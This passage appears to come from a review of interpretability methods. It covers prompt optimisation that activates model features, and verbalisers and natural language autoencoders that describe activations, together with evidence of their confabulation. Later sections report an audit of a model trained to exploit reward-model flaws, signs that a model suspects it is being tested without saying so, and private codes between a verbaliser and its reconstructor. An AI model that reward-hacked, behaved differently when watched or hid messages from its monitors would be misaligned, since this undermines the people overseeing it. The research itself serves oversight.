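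The best value of λ varies from feature to feature. If one prompt has an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 4, and another has 9 and 9, the second scores higher at λ = 0.5 (4.5 to 4) and the first scores higher at λ = 1 (2 to 0). EPO keeps a population of prompts, each with its own λ, so it doesn't have to choose a single value. The main experiments used eight prompts of 12 tokens, with λ between 0.1 and 10. In each of 300 rounds, every prompt produced 32 variants with one token changed, and for each λ the method kept the best prompt from the whole pool. Every 30 rounds it discarded all but one prompt, which helped it escape local optima.

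The resulting prompts range from fluent to strongly activating. The table shows four of them for a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 29 means that predicting each token is, on average, about as hard as choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | −0.11 | 25 |
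| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 29 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 62 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 1,559 |

The first two prompts differ only in the last token, so changing the full stop to "m" accounts for the whole rise from −0.11 to 2.27. A list of top passages rarely contains such a clean comparison. The four prompts still don't make it obvious what the neuron represents.

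Whether EPO beats a corpus search depends on how unusual the text may be. Thompson and colleagues compared the two on 350 random directions, using a corpus of 100 million tokens. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO produced higher activations. When they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end of the range for ordinary text, the corpus search did slightly better.

### ContextBench

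*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests such methods on sparse autoencoder latents. It includes 205 latents that differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or long stretches of text. The main comparison covers 102 latents from Gemma 2 2B.

They also proposed two changes to EPO, because replacing one token at a time often can't improve a fluent sentence. EPO-Assist periodically gives the current prompts to GPT-4o, which writes variations for EPO to refine. EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, along with some random ones. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest.

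The comparison includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range that Graham and colleagues chose to match human writing. GPT-4o was also tested on its own, given each latent's description and top passages.

| Method | Beats EPO | Beats the top corpus passages |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | 68.8% |
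| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 17.3% |

EPO and its variants nearly always produced a higher peak activation than the corpus passages. But some of the winning prompts may read very strangely, because a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, far above the 1,559 of the last prompt about "JLO". When the goal was instead a high average activation over the whole text, EPO beat the corpus passages on only 67% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting beat them on only 50%.

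Graham and colleagues also report how far each method exceeded the strongest corpus passage. EPO-Inpainting averaged 3.8 times that passage's activation, but this figure is doubtful because one corpus passage scored 35 on the same scale, and no corpus passage should score above 1. The win rates don't have this problem because they compare two methods on the same latent.

Constructed text can reveal what a latent's top passages or published description miss. The top passages for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with prompts that mention famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading published description, and GPT-4o, which relied on that description, failed to activate the latent well. The constructed prompts indicated that it mostly responds to the number "1".

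### ADAPT

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso and colleagues attribute many failures of earlier methods to the search itself. They checked GCG's estimates by running the model on the suggested swaps. Tokens with better estimates were hardly more likely to improve the prompt, although the largest improvements tended to come from the top-ranked tokens. The estimates also undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. When they ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on any corpus passage.

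ADAPT therefore begins without gradients. It extends many short texts with tokens that the model considers likely, sometimes inserting a token in the middle, and keeps the texts that activate the latent most. It then improves the best ones over 25 rounds. About half the rounds use GCG's swaps, and the rest use replacements that the model predicts. ADAPT divides the texts into three groups and reserves places for each, so that variants of one early success can't displace all the others. A fluency penalty grows in the later rounds.

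The main test used 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, the researchers divided its activation on the constructed prompt by its activation on the strongest known corpus passage, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the latent more strongly than any known passage did. They also ranked the prompt against the top 15 passages.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST on 84.0%. BEAST only adds likely tokens to the end of a text and keeps the best results. GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which helps explain why combining the two approaches worked well across layers.

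EPO did worse than GCG here, though it did better in ContextBench. This is probably mainly because Cardoso and colleagues counted raw activation, while ContextBench discarded most of GCG's prompts for being too unpredictable. EPO also had only 50 rounds in the ADAPT test, down from 300 in the original experiments, and divided them among several levels of fluency.

A high activation is useful only if people can understand the prompt. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, rated prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus passages). Krippendorff's α for their ratings was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

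However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each latent and its top passages. The test therefore measured whether they could recognise a known pattern in the prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. A prompt could also score at most 4 if its pattern differed from the passages, so the scale undervalued prompts that revealed something about the latent that was not apparent from the passages.

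### Whether the text needs to be fluent

Thompson and colleagues argued for fluent prompts because ordinary language makes up a tiny part of all possible prompts, so a search for activation alone ends in gibberish. They also found that measuring fluency with a larger language model made the prompts easier to understand. Graham and colleagues add that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use and to reflect patterns that hold more widely. In vision, the earlier paper *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reports that a learned model of realistic images made feature visualisations easier to interpret.

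Cardoso and colleagues tested the idea by adding a fluency penalty to GCG, with λ between 0.3 and 9. Larger penalties lowered the activation across a set of 50 mostly difficult latents. The raters found prompts made with λ = 1 about as hard to interpret as those made without a penalty. Among the unpenalised prompts, those with higher activation tended to be clearer (correlation 0.645), and nearly all those that activated a latent more strongly than the best corpus passage were interpretable.

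This is good evidence that a person can recognise a feature in broken text, but weaker evidence that fluency never helps. The raters saw prompts made with only one strength of fluency penalty, and GCG applied it from the start, when it can keep the search from reaching a good prompt. ADAPT applies its penalty late, so its high ratings aren't evidence against fluency. The researchers also added ten latents to the rating test because the prompts for those latents had reached high activations, which may have somewhat inflated the correlation.

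Part of the disagreement is about what fluency means. Graham and colleagues found that low cross-entropy correlated closely with people's ratings of fluency (0.94), but they note that very low values often come from repeating a word. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the penalty favoured fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the start of a prompt, because the model gave them a high probability there. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) applied EPO's objective to concept vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy. Their most effective prompts were often fragmented or in several languages, so they treat fluency as closeness to the model's training text, not as readability.

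On that reading, a fluency term still helps show whether a feature responds to a pattern in ordinary text, but it shouldn't be so strong, or applied so early, that the search never finds the pattern.

### Two features in one prompt

An optimiser can also look for text that activates two latents at once, which a corpus may not contain. Simply adding the two activations doesn't work well, because the search can raise one and ignore the other. Shabalin and colleagues used a different score, which Cardoso and colleagues adopted:

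score = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and 10 and 0 all sum to 10. With this formula they score 5,120, about 3,260 and 10 respectively, so the search favours balanced activations.

Shabalin and colleagues looked for a prompt that would activate two GPT-2 latents on the same token, one for Wonder Woman and one for the legalisation of drugs. The prompt they had written themselves ended in "Wonder-weed", but one latent was active on "Wonder-" and the other on "weed". EPO found a prompt that activated both on the same token, but only when the fluency penalty was very low.

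Cardoso and colleagues combined a Gemma latent for the Marvel films with one for magnets. ADAPT's prompt was "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so a reader can see that "Stark magnet" fits both latents, despite the nonsense before it. Two latents can't be combined if each responds to a different single token, because no position in the text can suit both.

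### What constructed text adds to found passages

Constructed text can separate properties that always occur together in a corpus. Nearly every caption about food contains words such as "a" and "and", so a search of captions could hardly show whether a network ignores them. For one neuron in the caption network that predicts visual features, the best corpus text was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", which reached an activation of 48.44. The constructed text "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" has no such words and reached 64.46. Poerner and colleagues found that this network's best constructed texts rarely included these words, and inferred that the network ignores them.

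The constructed text may also contain words that don't contribute to the activation, possibly including "fangs". Thompson and colleagues checked for such words by trying 32 replacements for each token and recording how far the activation fell. In one early-layer neuron, the last few tokens mattered most, while a neuron in layer 17 depended on earlier context.

Strange prompts are harder to interpret when their strangeness raises the activation. The neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example" and "i.e." also responds strongly to "example f.ie.", probably because that string activates several detectors at once. The string is a useful clue to how the neuron works, but a poor description of the text that normally activates it. As with synthetic images, researchers need to check the suspected pattern on ordinary inputs.

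Constructed prompts, like top passages, do not show a direction's weaker responses, such as the "example" neuron's responses to unrelated text. Another Pythia neuron responded to component words, list numbers and "depending" even at its highest activations, and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what it did.

A failed search is also weak evidence. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who did only the worst run would have missed what the neuron mainly responds to.

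These methods need no corpus, so they are convenient for a single new direction, such as a concept vector, but they are slow for a whole dictionary. One ADAPT run takes about 80 seconds, so covering all 16,384 latents of one Gemma autoencoder would take about 15 days on a single GPU. A corpus search can record the activations of all the latents in one pass.

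## Training models to put activations into words

The methods described so far mostly return words, passages or prompts, and someone still has to work out what these have in common. A verbaliser is a language model that instead describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It usually explains a single activation or the activations of a short stretch of text, though some verbalisers also accept other vectors, such as the direction of an SAE latent. The explanations are easy to read, but it is much harder to check whether they are true of the activation.

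### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a language model to put activations into words without training it for the task. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. Run the model under study, called the target model, on a text and store the activation at one token.
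2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder and a question about it.
3. Run the verbaliser on this prompt, replacing its own activation at the placeholder with the stored one.
4. Let the verbaliser write an answer.

The second prompt for "bank" in "They fished from the bank" might be "What kind of place is X?" The verbaliser never receives the sentence about fishing, so an answer such as "the edge of a river" would suggest that the activation encodes that meaning.

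A copy of the target model can put the target's activations into words without training, but its answer depends on the wording of the prompt and on which layer receives the activation. Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of trying every layer and counting the method as correct if any answer was correct, which gives the method many attempts at each question.

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed later in 2024, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Its data come from conversations in which an assistant follows an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser receives the activations from a whole segment of the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Researchers know the right answer from the instruction, so they can train the verbaliser to give it.

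Activation oracles learn from a wider range of questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put one placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation v to the vector h that the oracle has computed at that placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer have a suitable strength. If h were (0, 6, 0) and v were the fishing "bank" (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, the formula would double v to (4, 2, 4) and add it to h, giving (4, 8, 4).

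The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones the activations were taken from. These last examples need no labels, so they can be made from any text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each of which other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have succeeded by repeating the input, and it had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. However, the oracles often guess wrong,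 and they are not trained to express uncertainty.

Some of these problems come from the training questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, which would encourage an oracle to guess or stay vague. They built a replacement dataset from the target model's own written reasoning. Another language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. With this dataset and some smaller changes, the score on a new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

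The improved oracles still often invent details, so Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

### Whose knowledge the verbaliser reports

A verbaliser has world knowledge that does not come from the activation. If it receives an activation from a sentence about the United States and outputs that the currency is the dollar, it may have extracted only the country from the activation and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

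Li and colleagues tested this on six sets of factual questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalisers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a verbaliser trained on LatentQA averaged 64% and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same language model also scored 64% when given the original text and no activations, so these questions can't show whether a verbaliser reports anything the target model added to its input.

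For a stricter test, the researchers made PersonaQA, a set of biographies of invented people, listing each person's country, favourite food, favourite board game and other attributes. They fine-tuned the target model on the biographies but did not give them to the verbaliser. When the attributes matched stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA verbaliser got 42% of the board games right. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 1%. Across the shuffled set, its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target model had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero.

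The activations contained at least some of the facts. In a further test with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe averaged 25% accuracy, where chance is 10%. The verbalisers still scored zero, even after Li and colleagues had trained one of them on similar biographies. The probe had the advantage of learning each attribute from labelled activations and choosing from a short list, while the verbalisers had to produce the answer as free text.

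Broader training helps somewhat. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test, an untrained verbaliser scored about 5%, activation oracles for three open models scored about 14%, and an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. So verbalisers can extract some information that only the target model contains, but they miss most of it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training on questions also limits researchers to questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from the activations alone. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), and Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one. An NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a passage of English in place of the list of latents.

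An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model.

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h replaces the embedding of one special token. It writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads z without seeing h. A learned linear map then turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.
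3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of the loss ‖h − ĥ‖².

All activations are rescaled to length 1, so the loss depends only on the angle between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ, and equals 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ). Suppose h comes from the fishing "bank". If the verbaliser writes "a place beside water" and the reconstructor returns the direction of "shore", the cosine is 0.89 and the loss is 0.22. If it instead writes "a financial institution" and the reconstructor returns the direction of the borrowing "bank", the cosine is 0.44 and the loss is 1.11, so training would favour the first explanation.

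Copies of the target model can't do these tasks at first, and training them directly proved unstable. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and prompted it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This warm-start gives the explanations their style, but it means the verbaliser is first trained on another model's guesses.

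Training then switches from the summaries to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with a smaller loss more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the new explanations.

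The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

On fraction of variance explained (FVE), always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gave an average loss of 0.8, an average loss of 0.22 would give an FVE of 0.72. The warm-start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

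The loss does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm-start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To look for hidden codes in the final NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

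### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can edit an explanation and test how the edit affects the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit.

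They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's activation at the line break:

h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

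The direction might have made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning. Another experiment is less open to this objection. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited explanations to state that even numbers were penalised and built a direction from the change. Steering with this direction produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, though the edit named no particular number. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce that behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

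NLAs also helped in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. An AI agent with an NLA could discover this motive without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the information about the flaws may not have come from the activations, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model and could have had that information in its own weights. The source may not matter to an auditor, but Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity in earlier verbalisers.

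### How many of the claims are true

The explanation of the rhyme also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt. NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are claims that the source text does not support. For one passage about Korean history, the explanation named a historical record that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the NLA's claims about the text were false, and that this share stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, the NLA's claims were right 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.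 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading NLA explanations for recurring themes and checking any conclusion by other means.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. An AI judge divided each explanation into individual claims and compared them with the text up to the activation. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation listed three other names.

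The judge counted a claim as supported only if the text stated or implied it. A correct report of something the model had inferred or was about to write could therefore count as unsupported, so these figures don't exactly measure how often claims about the activation are false. They still mean that a reader can't rely on a detail just because it appears in an explanation.

Yet the explanations were informative. Another judge, which saw an explanation but not the text, answered questions about topic, grammar and similar properties with 79% to 86% accuracy. It picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. An explanation with the wrong names can still show that the text is about a singer's real name, which is enough to rule out nine unrelated continuations.

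Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs on three open models and tracked them over time. Confabulation seemed to increase as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 between the FVE and a "confabulation index". But this index also counts writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and repetition:

index = ½ × (claim risk / initial claim risk + defects / initial defects)

Claim risk is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted. If it rose from 70% to 80% while writing defects doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per explanation, the index would rise from 1 to 1.57, mostly because of the defects. In the actual runs, claim risk rose by at most about 11 percentage points. The correlations are therefore stronger evidence that the explanations get worse overall than that they become much less true. The two correlated quantities also both change as training goes on, so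 the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

### False explanations that reconstruct well

Zhang and Turner used Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the outcome depends on the warm-start. In one run, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor.

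They then prompted Claude to write false summaries and started an NLA from those. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from ordinary summaries, but only 0.7% of the claims it produced were true of the text. For the ordinary NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm-start to 7.6% at the end of training, close to the 7.4% that Lek and colleagues found supported in Anthropic's NLA for the same model.

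The false summaries often kept the text's general theme and nearly always quoted its last word correctly. This may account for most of the reconstruction, because an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of the summaries, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment covers one small model and fewer documents than Anthropic used, but it shows that an NLA can reach a high FVE with explanations that are almost entirely false.

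Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined which claims the reconstruction depends on. He replaced 1,517 specific claims by the same released Qwen NLA, one at a time, with false alternatives and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only 2.1% of the changes made a noticeable difference at a moderate threshold. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing whole explanations barely affected the reconstruction, but hiding the content words ruined it, so it seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

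Dingeto studied small models trained on artificial stories, where every fact was known, and found that the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. The verbaliser produced false wording that its own reconstructor used to recover the activation. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of that wording but still benefited from true claims. This differs from the paraphrase results for Claude, perhaps because a fixed story template makes such codes easier to form.

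Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During training, small linear classifiers read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, but a separate probe could tell true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't explain an already trained model without altering it.

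### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. An explanation usually fits many possible activations, and the reconstructor has to answer with a single vector. The smallest average loss it can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the mean of all the activations that fit the explanation. Information that narrows down the possibilities without changing their mean earns no reward.

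Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average to zero, as all four do, so the best possible loss is 2 with or without the explanation.

Flow-NLA replaces this task with denoising. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, x = a·h + b·(random noise), where a² + b² = 1, and has to separate the activation from the noise. Suppose a = b and h is (1, 0). The noisy copy might be (0.5, 0.5), which is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best estimate of h is (0.30, 0.30), with a squared error of 0.58. Adding the explanation "horizontal" rules out (0, 1) and moves the estimate to (0.61, 0), which cuts the error to 0.15. The verbaliser's reward is the negative sum of such errors over many noise levels, so it depends on the whole range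 of activations that fit the explanation.

The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same models.

| Model and method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
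| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B, ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation on all three models with little loss of information, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Its reward still measures how well the text helps recover an activation, and a false claim can help with that. The method mostly prevents the increase in confabulation that ordinary training causes.

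### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that even an NLA with perfect reconstruction could misdescribe what an activation does. In their example, an explanation links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and includes the claim that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, so the reconstruction may be just as good without the claim about bad news, which is the part that describes what the activation does. A false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would earn the same score if it moved the reconstructed vector by the same amount.

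The deletion tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fit this argument. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do well because they tend to be closest. The tests covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing.

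Steering is harder to reconcile with the title of their paper, because it tests an explanation by its effect on the target model. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed a state that influences the rhyme. They reply that this evidence comes from the model's output after steering, and that the reconstruction score would be the same for any wording that produced the same vector. They seem right about the score, but besides identifying an activation, the experiment tests a prediction of how the model's behaviour will change when the content of the explanation changes, and the prediction is right about half the time.

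The edit changed which animal the explanation mentioned but did not test its claim that the model was planning a rhyme. Replacing one animal with another could have the same effect whether the activation is a plan or just an association with carrots that makes "rabbit" more likely later. Similarly, Šekrst and Geld suggest that the direction for "penalised" may have acted like an added instruction, in which case its effect would not show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

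This matters most when no one can observe what the explanation describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. They became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The activations evidently differ between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations represented that a prompt looks artificial, rather than a suspicion of being tested.

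One proposed check uses the NLA's reconstructor and takes fairly little compute. A researcher edits a clause about what the state does and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a related limit: no reconstruction score can guarantee that a person will interpret an explanation the way the reconstructor does. If the verbaliser swapped the words "river" and "money" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back, the loss would not change, but a person would misunderstand every explanation that contained either word.

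He also measured how much readers can learn from the explanations, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. An AI judge ranked the accounts using only the NLA's explanation. The score is the judge's improvement over its result with mismatched explanations, divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, if the judge got 0.40 with mismatched explanations and 0.55 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the score would be 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

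Judges could often tell which conversation an explanation came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen. But the AI judge scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it had to pick the true account of a conversation from the close alternatives. The same judge scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The score was 19% with an activation oracle's answer in place of the explanation and at most 7% with the logit lens, so the weakness is not specific to NLAs.

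### Predicting what the model will do

A reader can learn what a conversation contains by reading it, so a verbaliser would be more useful if it revealed why the model behaved as it did. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, and ran the model again without the hint to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

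In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on a wider range of behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for surprising responses in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short program could return. After the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did.

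An AI agent then read each original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the target model. None of these tools improved the predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Agents based on models from three companies gave the same result.

The tools influenced the agents' answers, sometimes helpfully, but misleading outputs cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA explanations explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

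This is a hard test for a method that describes one activation at a time, because the effect of an edit depends on everything the model computes afterwards. The agents also had the full conversation, which often contains enough clues to guess the cause. But the activation oracle did better than earlier methods in the secret-word test, where the text did not contain the answer.
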